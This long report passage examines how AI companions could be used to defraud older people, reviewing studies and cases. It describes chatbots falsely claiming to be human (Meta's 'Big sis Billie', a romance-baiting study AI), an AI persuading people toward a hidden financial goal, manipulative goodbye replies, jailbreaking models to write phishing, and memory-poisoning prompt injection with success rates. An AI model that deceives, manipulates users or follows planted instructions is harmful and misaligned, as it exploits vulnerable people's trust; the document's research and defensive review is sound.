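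The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and felt connection. The AI also scored higher on whether volunteers expected their partner to keep promises, but that lead was not statistically significant. About 46% of volunteers (roughly ten people) installed the AI's app, compared with 18% (roughly four) who installed the human's.

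Some volunteers briefly suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its denials and excuses. One described its company as "almost addictive". In a separate test, commercial safety filters did not correctly flag any of the researchers' simulated romance-baiting chats.

### How far the result carries over

The trust result is reasonably convincing for such a small study, because each volunteer rated both partners. The compliance result is much weaker, and Gressel and colleagues give no p-value for it. Ten volunteers installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Under the exact form of McNemar's test, which suits paired yes-or-no answers in small samples, that difference would be significant only if all four who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's.

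The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with a different pretext. The AI's persona had mentioned helping a friend with the app two days earlier, so its request built on a story it had already told. Some people may simply have found a productivity app more useful.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their ordinary work. Experienced fraudsters might have done better. The AI could reply within minutes and start a new conversation when the volunteer went quiet, and volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. Its advantage may therefore have come largely from attentiveness, which the older people interviewed by Shi and colleagues also valued. A criminal would benefit from that advantage whatever its cause, but these results do not show that the AI's individual messages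 were more persuasive.

Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which probably raised compliance because installing an app they suggested would have seemed fairly safe. Installing a free app is also a very small favour compared with $40,000. So the 46% figure can't be read as the chance that an attached user would hand over money.

The volunteers ranged in age from 18 to over 65, and most had a degree. Gressel and colleagues plausibly argue that less digitally experienced people might be easier to deceive, but the study had too few older participants to test this. The study shows that software can sustain a friendship for a week and that some people will then do it a small favour. Ruth's relationship has lasted 14 months, about 60 times as long, which could make her much more willing to comply, but no experiment here covers a period close to that.

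### When the user knows it is an AI

Perhaps the most important difference between Ruth and the volunteers is that she knows her companion is a machine. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments with 492 people, using a text version of a procedure in which strangers get to know each other through increasingly personal questions. In the emotional conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to a human partner, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human.

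This suggests that the AI in the romance-baiting study would have lost some or all of its lead if the volunteers had known they were talking to an AI. The result matters most for bots that pose as people, since their success may depend on the lie. It is less reassuring about companion AI, because it comes from first meetings and people may still trust an AI that has lost its advantage over a human stranger. The British participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew from the start that they were talking to an AI, and many grew attached anyway. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. They were twice as likely to do this as people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter study.

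Bastian Schiller, one of Kleinert's co-authors, drew a similar distinction in idw's press release on the research, *Artificial Intelligence can generate a feeling of intimacy* (2026). He thinks regulation will help decide whether AI becomes a worthwhile supplement to social life or a means of manipulating emotional closeness. Telling users that they are talking to an AI is worthwhile, but it would not protect someone who already knows this and is attached to the AI anyway.

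### Persuasion about money

People will also take financial guidance from an AI they have just started talking to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About 3,300 of them did an investing task, in which they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then discussed the choice with the AI, which had a hidden goal of promoting one of the funds. Others read cards slanted toward the same fund.

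The table shows how many people moved most of their money to the promoted fund after first favouring the other one. It also shows how many then staked a real bonus of about a dollar on the strategy they had chosen.

| | Switched to the promoted fund | Staked real money |
|---|---|---|
| AI told to use manipulative tactics | 65% (327 of 502) | 62% (713 of 1,144) |
| AI given only the goal | 62% (314 of 504) | 60% (686 of 1,145) |
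| Cards | 35% (153 of 435) | 52% (531 of 1,020) |

The AI nearly doubled the share of people who changed their minds, but its effect was smaller when real money was involved. About one in five people wanted to discuss applying the strategy to their own finances with a professional, and the AI did not significantly increase that share. Hypothetical choices probably overstate how much a chatbot can influence what people do with their savings.

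Explicitly telling the AI to manipulate people made no significant difference to either result in the table. An AI told not to deceive anyone, but which still had a fund to promote, did about as well as one told to manipulate. A rule banning guilt trips and false urgency in companions would therefore leave most of this influence in place. Participants also did not readily notice the hidden goal. When asked whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves, they gave it an average of 3.8 out of 5 in both versions.

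The effect depends on the subject. In a similar task about health supplements, the AI that had only the goal was no more persuasive than the cards, and was less persuasive by one measure. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States. Akbulut and colleagues did not focus on older people, and their participants had no prior relationship with the AI.

The idea that attachment would make such persuasion stronger therefore still rests on reasoning. Attachment could have this effect by making a refusal feel unkind. De Freitas points out that people in close relationships want to give care as well as receive it, and that a companion that appears distressed can appeal to that wish. Some companion apps already make such appeals when users try to leave. De Freitas predicts that they will work better on more attached users, and suggests that older people who have lost relatives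 or pets may be especially vulnerable because they have fewer others to care for. The AI in the romance-baiting study made a mild appeal of this kind by pretending to be ill on the fourth day. But every volunteer received the same plan, so the experiment can't show whether sympathy made anyone more willing to install the app three days later.

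## Bots that pose as people and criminals who pose as the companion

Ruth knows that her companion is software, but some people are wrong about who or what is talking to them. A bot can pose as a human friend, lover or relative. A criminal can pose as the companion a user already has, as in version A of Ruth's case. A companion can imitate a relative who is dead or far away, sometimes at the user's request. There is good evidence that bots pass for people, and victims have testified that criminals copied their relatives' voices. So far, the possibility of fraud by a false companion, or by a bot that imitates a dead husband, rests on reasoning alone.

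### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie"

The best-documented case involved a chatbot and no thief. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reconstructs it from the chat transcript and interviews with the family. Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the mental focus he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away. Apart from his family, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he often stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand.

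Wongbandue came across "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta had made, on Facebook Messenger. His first message was "T", apparently a typo. His daughter Julie said every reply from the bot after that was flirtatious. Wongbandue called Billie his sister, told it about his stroke and his confusion, and never asked for a romance. When he wrote that he wouldn't die before they met, the bot said its feelings went beyond sisterly love. He suggested waiting until they had met. The bot proposed a meeting, and he asked it several times whether it was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it replied. It then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

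On 25 March 2025 he started packing. Linda pointed out that he no longer knew anyone in the city, and she feared that someone was luring him there to rob him. She put Julie on the phone to him, kept him busy with an errand and a chat with the neighbours, and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him from leaving but persuaded him to carry a tracking tag. That evening he set off for the station at a jog. The family followed the tag on a map until it stopped by a university car park, where he had fallen and injured his head and neck. He died three days later, aged 76.

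Wongbandue had people around him who would notice if something was wrong. His wife and both his children spent the day trying to stop him, but none of them knew whom he was going to meet, because nobody opened Messenger until the day after his fall. When Julie saw the chat, she immediately recognised the "woman" as an AI. If she had seen it that morning, she could at least have told him that nobody was waiting at the address.

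Meta had labelled the bot as AI, but the labels were easy to miss. A notice that AI generated the messages appeared at the top of the chat, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" also appeared in small type under the character's name, next to a blue tick, Meta's mark for an authentic profile. The chat sat in the same inbox as his conversations with family and friends. New York now requires chatbots to disclose what they are at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. The entire exchange was about a thousand words long, so he might never have seen a three-hourly reminder.

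A truthful answer when he asked whether Billie was real might have helped more. Julie thinks it would probably have deterred him. Her view fits the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, in which people felt closer to an AI than to a human only when they thought the AI was human. But he was confused, so nobody can be sure that the truth would have stopped him.

Winters (2026), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, blamed the death on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Winters directs work on AI and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups. Sycophancy explains only part of the case, because the bot brought up romance itself and pressed on when Wongbandue suggested slowing down. It also didn't need a long relationship to persuade him. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving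 AI, classes the case as unintentional, and there is no sign that anyone wanted his money. A false claim to be human was enough to get a confused man out of the house at night against his family's pleas. A fraudster using such a bot would also ask for money.

### What Meta's rules allowed, and what has changed

Meta's internal standards for its chatbots at the time, a document of more than 200 pages that Reuters obtained, did not restrict bots from claiming to be real or proposing to meet users. The standards also permitted romantic roleplay with both adults and children. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages on romance with children but left those on adults unchanged. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters were still suggesting meetings and insisting that they were real people.

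In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX centre worried that lawmakers would concentrate on keeping children out and leave lonely adults with little protection. Meta's own changes have followed that pattern. It moved to block romantic conversations with teenagers (The Decoder, *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*, 2025), then suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether (Diallo, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, 2026). On 31 August 2026, Meta's Instagram said it would recommend AI-generated influencers less widely if they hid that they were AI (TechRepublic, *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*, 2026). But that policy covers profiles that people follow, whereas Billie was a chat character.

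Meta doesn't appear to have announced any rule that stops its characters from claiming to be human when they talk to adults, though it may have changed its internal standards without saying so. Two senators on the Senate Aging Committee, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), cited Wongbandue's death when they wrote to ask the FTC to look at chatbots and older people. In July 2026 Senator Gillibrand's office released further letters asking Meta and eight other AI companies what safeguards they have built for older users and how they track deaths and financial losses involving their products.

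### Cloned voices

Criminals have more often used AI to pose as people the victim already knows. Deborah Del Mastro, from California, told the Aging Committee in July 2026 about a caller who claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. She heard a voice on the line that sounded like her daughter's. "It was absolutely her voice," she testified (IANS, *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens*, 2026). The ordeal lasted five and a half hours, and she sent $5,400 before she learned that her daughter had been safe all along.

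The method is several years old. *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Schildhorn, 2023) describes a February 2020 call that used the voice of Schildhorn's son. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer who advises companies on AI, knows of no earlier example. According to his *Prepared Testimony* (Ferraro, 2026), Schildhorn nearly wired $9,000 in bail money and stopped only because his real son called.

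Neither victim could prove that software had produced the voice. A frightened parent might mistake a sobbing stranger for their daughter, and swindlers were faking family emergencies long before they could clone voices. The survey figures are even less reliable. Ferraro cites an estimate by Hiya, a company that sells protection against unwanted calls, that 26% of people in the UK received a call with a cloned voice within 12 months and that 35% of those lost money. That would mean about one person in 11 lost money this way in a year, which is hard to believe. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether a voice was fake.

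Even so, criminals can clearly use voice cloning. Winters cites a 2025 assessment in which Consumer Reports found that most of the major voice-cloning services it examined lacked basic safeguards, such as checking that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. Both parents treated a familiar voice as proof of who was calling, and Ruth would probably do the same with her companion's voice.

### Could someone pose as the companion?

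Ferraro's survey of AI fraud against older people covers fake celebrity endorsements, calls from false officials, AI imitations of relatives and fake romantic partners. It includes no case in which a criminal posed as the victim's own AI companion. Such cases may still have happened, but a victim might report one as a fake app or a support scam, or never realise that the companion was false.

Criminals already have what they need to pose as a companion or its maker. False technical support is among the most common frauds against older people, and Americans of all ages reported $2.1 billion in losses from it to the FBI in 2025, according to Winters. Someone claiming to work for the companion's maker would have a plausible excuse to call, and a user afraid of losing the companion would have good reason to cooperate. A copycat app could deceive a user who has bought a new phone and is searching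 for the old companion. The companion's voice may also be easier to copy than a relative's. A criminal who wanted to copy Del Mastro's daughter had to find a recording of her, but if a vendor gives every customer the same voice, any customer can record a sample.

The impostor would lack the companion's shared history with Ruth, but a warm manner might partly make up for that, as it did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Ruth's memory is also unreliable, so she might blame it for a gap in the conversation.

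### The phishing test

An impostor can exploit only people who respond. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) measured how often older people respond to phishing emails written by chatbots. Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to recruit 108 older volunteers from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, with links that led to a harmless page explaining the study.

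Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. The researchers sent 268 emails, so about one in 22 succeeded. One successful email offered a free coffee at a charity event. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

Heiding and Lermen overstate what happened by calling these 12 people "compromised". The 12 opened a link but didn't enter a password or send any money. With so few volunteers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The study didn't compare the messages with emails written by people, so it can't show that AI made them more effective. Heiding and Lermen think the volunteers were more careful because they knew they had joined a study about emails, but knowing this could equally have made an odd email seem safe to open.

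The test is better evidence that AI reduces the work of running a scam than that it makes scams more convincing. A response to one email in 22 is a good return for a criminal whose software writes thousands, though it would be a poor one for a person writing each message by hand. The researchers also made 240 requests for scam messages to six leading models of 2025. GPT-5 and Claude were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied with at least one type of request 70% of the time or more. Companies have released newer models since, so these rates apply only to the 2025 models.

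None of the emails is reported to have posed as a companion, but companies do email users on a companion's behalf. According to Winters, Character.AI regularly emails people who have talked to one of its characters. It uses the subject line to tell them that the character has sent a message, and includes a personal preview to tempt them to open it. A criminal could imitate such an email as easily as an offer of coffee, and the recipient would already have received real ones.

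### Fewer warning signs

Advice on avoiding fraud mostly teaches people to look for warning signs. Clumsy wording used to be a reliable one, but as Winters points out, AI has largely removed it. Other signs remain when a criminal uses a bot to pose as a person. The voice may sound flat, or the replies may come too fast and at all hours. The supposed friend never manages to meet. Some volunteers in the romance-baiting study noticed such signs and briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI.

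That suspicion doesn't help Ruth, because she already believes she is talking to an AI, and nearly all the signs that might expose an impostor are normal for her companion. She expects a flat voice and instant replies at three in the morning, and she knows her companion can't meet her. It often starts the conversation, so an unexpected message wouldn't seem odd. If it sounds different one day, the cause could be a product update, which vendors release every few weeks.

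Ruth would also find it harder to check whether she was dealing with an impostor. The son's phone call ended the fraud against Schildhorn, and Del Mastro's daughter turned out to be reachable and safe. Relatives can be contacted separately or through other people who know them, but nobody except Ruth knows her companion. If an impostor phones her, she could ask the real device whether it called, but she would first need a reason to doubt the call. The device's answer might also be unreliable, since chatbots tend to agree with what a user suggests. If she has installed a copycat app, she may have no other companion to ask.

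This argument is an inference, and it has weaknesses. A companion cannot plausibly have been kidnapped or need bail, so an impostor cannot use the panic that drives many voice-cloning frauds. Some older people are also wary of any software that brings up money. If Ruth's companion has never mentioned money and she knows it never would, a request for $40,000 would expose the impostor. That sign would be weak for users who already discuss money with their companions.

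Heiding and Lermen point out that a fraudulent message and an honest one can be identical, so neither people nor better filters can reliably tell them apart by content. They recommend cryptographic checks that confirm who sent a message. For a companion, that would mean giving the user a simple sign of authenticity that a copy could not reproduce.

### Bots that imitate relatives

People often knowingly choose a companion that imitates a relative, so it may involve no crime or deception. Researchers call a chatbot that simulates a dead person a griefbot or deadbot. *Generative Ghosts* (2024) explains that someone else usually builds it after the death, from text the person wrote. The dead person has therefore seldom agreed to it. The company HereAfter instead interviews people while they are alive, so that relatives can later talk to a chatbot that draws on their stories. In China, firms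 that sell "digital immortality" had thousands of customers by 2024.

Mourners seem to find comfort in these bots. *Remember You* (2026) reviews earlier studies that describe a feeling of unconditional presence and a private place to talk, where one can expect an answer. Older people who confide in ordinary chatbots value much the same things. *Remember You* notes that researchers still know little about how such conversations affect a person's memories of the dead. Unlike a photograph, a bot imitating Ruth's husband keeps producing new sentences, and over time she could credit him with opinions he never held, including opinions about her money.

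*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) warns that a company might, without being asked, build a "griefbot" that imitates someone's late grandfather and charge the family $9.99 a month to use it. Griefbots might also slip product recommendations into conversation or be used for fraud. The paper's evidence for the fraud risk is that criminals already clone the voices of living relatives. It doesn't report a case in which a griefbot was used to defraud anyone.

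The concern is still reasonable. Ruth's long marriage would make her more likely to trust a recommendation from a bot that imitated her late husband, and she could not ring him to ask whether he meant it. A bot that imitated a living son would be easier to expose, because one call to the son would show that he had never asked for a loan. With mild memory loss, Ruth might also forget that she was talking to a simulation, even if she had understood this at first. Wongbandue believed Billie was real despite the small "AI" label under her name.

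Meta forbids users of its character-building tool to imitate real people without their consent, or anyone who died within the past 100 years, but it has enforced these rules inconsistently. ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots*, a newsletter's summary of NBC News reporting, describes many characters that broke the rules, including one of Hitler. If Meta's reviewers missed someone that famous, they would be unlikely to recognise a user's late husband. China has drafted a ban on companions that imitate older users' relatives, which would also remove those that widows had asked for.

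## Taking control of a companion the user already trusts

In version B of Ruth's case, someone else controls her real companion, so a sign that the companion is authentic wouldn't help her. The hijacker also gets what an impostor has to fake, including 14 months of shared history. There is no documented case of anyone using a hijacked companion to take an older person's money. Security researchers have documented stolen chatbot logins, attempts to plant memories and leaked conversations, but not among older users in particular.

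### Stolen logins

Thieves often get passwords through infostealers, malicious programs that copy the logins saved on a computer or phone. According to IBM (2026), infostealers exposed more than 300,000 ChatGPT logins in 2025, though an exposed login may never have been misused.

With Ruth's login, an intruder could read what she has said about her savings, her family and the hours she spends alone. Many chatbots also let the account holder edit saved memories or give standing instructions, so the intruder might influence what the companion tells her without speaking to her. The intruder could also try extortion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which criminals copy someone's companion and threaten to mistreat the copy. Threatening to delete the original would be simpler, and probably just as frightening to someone who depends on it.

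Ruth might notice very little. A patient thief would leave her password alone, because changing it would lock her out and lead her to ask for help. The vendor might email her about a new sign-in, but someone who uses a tabletop robot only by talking to it may never check the email account used to set it up.

The main safeguard is a second check at sign-in, such as a passkey or a code sent to the user's phone. This stops a thief who has only the password. Some infostealers also copy the token that keeps a device signed in, so the vendor should repeat the check before anyone changes the companion's instructions or downloads its conversations.

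A flaw in the app can give an attacker access without the password. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes a companion app in which a malicious app on the same phone could read the conversation and insert fake messages. Oversecured, which sells security scanning, did not report an actual attack. Only the developer can fix such a flaw, but users can reduce the risk by installing few other apps.

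### Access the user agreed to

A second check at sign-in won't keep Ruth's nephew out if the code goes to his phone. Ruth may have asked him to set up the companion, and he may have good reasons to keep managing it. But relatives and acquaintances commit most financial exploitation of older people, so his access deserves at least as much attention as a stranger's.

He could learn what Ruth has, whom she trusts and what she plans to put in her will. On products that read relatives' messages aloud, as the robot in the Japanese trial did, he could also speak in the companion's voice. If Ruth began to suspect him and confided in her companion, he could read that too and reassure her before she told anyone else.

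She would be unlikely to notice. She already thinks well of her nephew, so hearing the companion praise him would not surprise her, and if the companion started behaving strangely, she would ask him about it.

In care homes, the same access may extend to many employees. In *Deploying AI Companions in Elder Care*, Oliveri (2026), a lawyer who advises care providers, warns that portals for staff and families give more people access to intimate conversations and emotional profiles. Oliveri recommends that only appropriate staff see conversation summaries, and that the system log who opened them and who changed the settings. Providers should also prohibit companions from making urgent recommendations about money or discouraging residents from talking to staff and family.

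These are sensible controls, but a log protects Ruth only if someone other than the person managing her settings reads it. A care home can assign that job to a manager. In a private flat there may be nobody to do it, and a notice of changed settings would be useless if it went to the nephew who changed them. Separating the permissions would help more. Someone who fixes the wifi or adds a reminder doesn't need to read her conversations. The companion could also name the sender whenever it reads out a relative's message.

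There is no good evidence on how often relatives or carers misuse companions in this way. The risk is inferred from what the products allow relatives and carers to do and from how they already exploit older people.

### Planted memories and instructions

An outsider can also influence a companion without getting into the user's account. A large language model receives everything as one stream of text, including its maker's instructions, the user's words and any web page or email it reads. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model has no reliable way to separate instructions from information. An attacker can therefore put a sentence on a web page that the model may follow as a command. This is called prompt injection.

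A single successful attack can have a lasting effect because many assistants save facts about the user and load them into later conversations. If an assistant saves a sentence the attacker planted, it may treat that sentence as a fact about the user weeks later, usually with no record of where it came from.

Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 attempts by 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories. They typically used buttons that offered to summarise a page. One attempt told assistants to remember a financial blog as the go-to source on cryptocurrency. The attempts worked better on some assistants than on others. A criminal could try the same method to promote a fake investment.

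Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often such attacks work. They gave six leading models of the time ordinary documents, such as news articles and legal filings, containing hidden text intended to plant a false memory about the user. Some false memories were meant to change what the assistant told the user, and others to change the actions it took with tools. The table gives the range across the six models.

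| | Aimed at what the assistant tells the user | Aimed at what the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Saved the false memory | 64% to 99.8% | 6.5% to 97% |
| Retrieved it when a related subject came up | 90% to 95% | 94% to 98% |
| Followed it once retrieved | 42% to 85% | 60% to 89% |
| All three steps | 41% to 74% | 3% to 66% |

The 99.8% figure for GPT-5.5 measures only how often the model saved the planted memory. The complete attack still often worked when the user later raised a related subject. On unrelated subjects, it succeeded at most 1% of the time for conversation and at most 5% for actions. A planted memory about investments would therefore have little effect until Ruth talked about money.

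Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least likely to save the false memories. But when the researchers tried previously successful attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, 24 of 25 planted the memory on each site.

How often an attack succeeds depends on the design of the assistant's memory as well as on the model. Dash and colleagues ran two assistants, HERMES and OpenClaw, on the same model. HERMES saves information freely and loads it automatically at the start of each session, while OpenClaw saves more cautiously and searches its memory only when it decides to. Multiplying the success rates for saving and later use, and averaging across the types of attack, gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. They tested only one model, so the gap might differ on others.

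A companion is supposed to remember a great deal and bring it up unprompted, which probably makes it more like HERMES. But one that never reads email or web pages gives outsiders far fewer ways to plant anything. Neither study tested companion apps or older users, so the percentages don't measure Ruth's risk.

Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. That's reasonable advice for most people, but Ruth has mild memory loss and could easily delete a true memory or keep a false one. The wording may not help her either. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that assistants may summarise or rewrite what they save, so a planted memory need not resemble the text that planted it.

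The best filter Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs of manipulation, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Telling the model not to save memories from outside documents can work well until attackers adapt. In one test by Pulipaka and colleagues, carefully refined instructions cut the rate at which the model Kimi K2.6 saved false memories from 95% to 6%, but an attack tailored to the defence raised it to 65%.

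Checking information when the companion saves it seems more promising. Dash and colleagues recommend recording the source of every memory and limiting what the assistant may store from outside content. A companion could then treat "Ruth trusts this investment firm" differently if it came from a web page rather than from Ruth.

### Leaked conversations

A leak can reveal enough about a user to make a criminal's later approach convincing, even though it doesn't give the criminal control of the companion. In October 2025, Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* reported that Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat had exposed the conversations of more than 400,000 people. Their developer had left a server open to anyone who knew its address. According to heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*, the server stayed open from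 late August to mid-September.

*Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) reports that the server held more than 43 million messages, over 600,000 images and videos, internet addresses, device identifiers and purchase records. It apparently held no names or email addresses, but criminals could match the identifiers with data from earlier leaks. The purchase records showed that some users had spent as much as $18,000 in the apps. A fraudster could use such records to find people who are probably attached to a chatbot and have money to spend.

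A leak in April 2026 made users of MyLovely.AI easier to identify. According to Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026), the leak affected 106,362 registered users and linked their email addresses to the requests they had typed for sexual images. Someone posted the database on a dark web forum.

These apps offered romantic or sexual companions, and probably few of their users were in their eighties. Older people who confide in a chatbot are more likely to use a general one, and those leak too. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a researcher could open 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, including complete chat histories. Some of those users were probably lonely older people. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) gives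 a different count for the same app, 406 million records from over 18 million users.

If Ruth's chat history leaked, a fraudster could have, before the first call, the personal details that workers in scam compounds have to coax out of a target. The history could also reveal the date her husband died and how her companion talks to her, which would help the impostor in version A. Ruth wouldn't notice the leak, and if a caller knew things she had told only her companion, she might take that as proof that the caller was who they claimed to be.

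Ruth can't secure the vendor's servers, but the vendor can encrypt conversations, restrict access to them and delete old ones. Deletion is the surest protection because deleted conversations can't be leaked. Many companion apps seem to fall short. SecurityBrief UK's *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (2026) reports that Oversecured examined 17 of them and found a possible route to stored conversations in 10. Privacy promises are also unreliable. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that the developer of Seewa AI could read every chat despite telling users they were encrypted. Conversations can also change hands lawfully. Bradbury's *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (2026) describes a bankruptcy sale of Character.AI in which they would do so.

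### Companions that can pay or send messages

If Ruth's companion can only talk, a hijacker still has to persuade her to move her money. That may take weeks, and at any point she could refuse, mention it to a friend or meet a bank clerk who asks questions. If the companion can make payments itself, most of these obstacles disappear. A stolen login or one planted memory might be enough to take the money, and Ruth's attachment would matter mainly because it had led her to give the companion access to her account.

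A compromised assistant that can send messages could also write to Ruth's niece that everything is fine, or cancel a visit, to keep away the person most likely to notice the theft. Meanwhile, it could keep reassuring Ruth. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) notes that a compromised assistant can exploit its own user's trust, for instance by simulating empathy before manipulating them.

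OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026) records an attack in which malware stole configuration files, access keys and memory logs from OpenClaw, an assistant that can act for its user. The keys could let a thief into connected services, and the logs could show what the owner had been doing. The report doesn't identify any older victims.

Asking Ruth to confirm each payment would help only if the request reached her outside the conversation, for example through her bank. Otherwise, a hijacked companion could give her a false reason for the payment and ask her to approve it.

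### Why cases would be hard to see

If her nephew steered the companion, the bank's records would show only that Ruth had moved her own money. The evidence would be in the conversations and the record of changed settings, and he might be able to delete the conversations. Ruth might not remember who first suggested the transfer. Even if she complained, the FBI might never hear of her case, and if it did, it would probably count it as investment fraud. A victim of a leak would have even less evidence, because a well-informed caller could have got the same details from many places.

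The lack of known cases may also mean that such takeovers are rare. Few older Americans use a chatbot for company, and criminals don't need to hijack one to defraud them. Vendors are best placed to find out, since they can compare sign-ins and changed settings with what the companion later said about money. But someone who has lost $40,000 is likely to call the bank or the police rather than the vendor, and they have little reason to ask what was in the chat.

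## Manipulation by the company that runs the companion

In version C of Ruth's case, the vendor is using her attachment to sell her a partner's product. Nobody has faked or stolen anything. No vendor is known to have taken an older person's savings this way, but researchers have found companion apps pressing users to stay longer and to pay for affection.

Vendors earn money from subscriptions, purchases inside the app, advertising and users' data, and most of that income grows with use. They also store the conversations, so they can tell when someone is lonely. If Ruth has nobody to talk to on Sundays, her companion's vendor might learn that Sunday evening is the best time to offer her an upgrade. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares this to pollution because, even without malice, the company keeps the gains from heavy use while users, families and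 public services are left to deal with the resulting dependence and isolation.

The vendor's incentive depends on how it charges. A vendor that charges a flat subscription earns no more from a three-hour conversation than from a ten-minute one, and the longer one costs more to run. It mainly needs Ruth to keep her subscription.

### Manipulation that nobody designed

Suppose a vendor tests two versions of a companion and keeps the one that people talk to for longer. One version happens to answer goodbyes with a small complaint. Users stay an extra minute, so the vendor keeps that version and repeats the process. Eventually the companion complains every night, though no employee wrote or read the complaint.

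Training can also make a model manipulative. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices* (2025) point out that a model may learn to manipulate from examples in its training data. It may also learn this because developers reward replies that people rate highly, and flattery or guilt can earn a good rating. The investing experiment by Akbulut and colleagues is consistent with this, since the AI was persuasive even without instructions to manipulate.

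### What companions do when users say goodbye

A user who says goodbye tells the vendor that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and the share passed 50% among the most engaged users.

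The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the companions' replies to 200 goodbyes on each app. They judged the reply manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish.

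The average for the five apps other than Flourish was 37.4%. De Freitas and colleagues' summary gives this figure for 1,200 "real farewells", but software wrote the farewells, and the average for all six apps was 31%. The audit also didn't establish who was responsible for the clinginess. Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by its users, so some of it may have come from users, for example when they created a jealous boyfriend. The researchers don't know whether the rest came from developers' instructions or from training.

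To see whether such answers work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones taken from the audit. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, which used a plainer version of the ordinary farewell, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

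| Companion's answer to the goodbye | Share of manipulative answers in the audit | Average stay after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands a reply | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
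| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

A few companions in the audit simply ignored the goodbye, which the experiments did not test.

The hint kept people longest, and those who read it were no more inclined to quit than those who read an ordinary farewell. A company that tracked both measures would have good reason to keep using it. The study's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, counts messages sent and starts from a very low baseline. People sent an average of 0.2 messages after an ordinary farewell and 3.6 after the hint.

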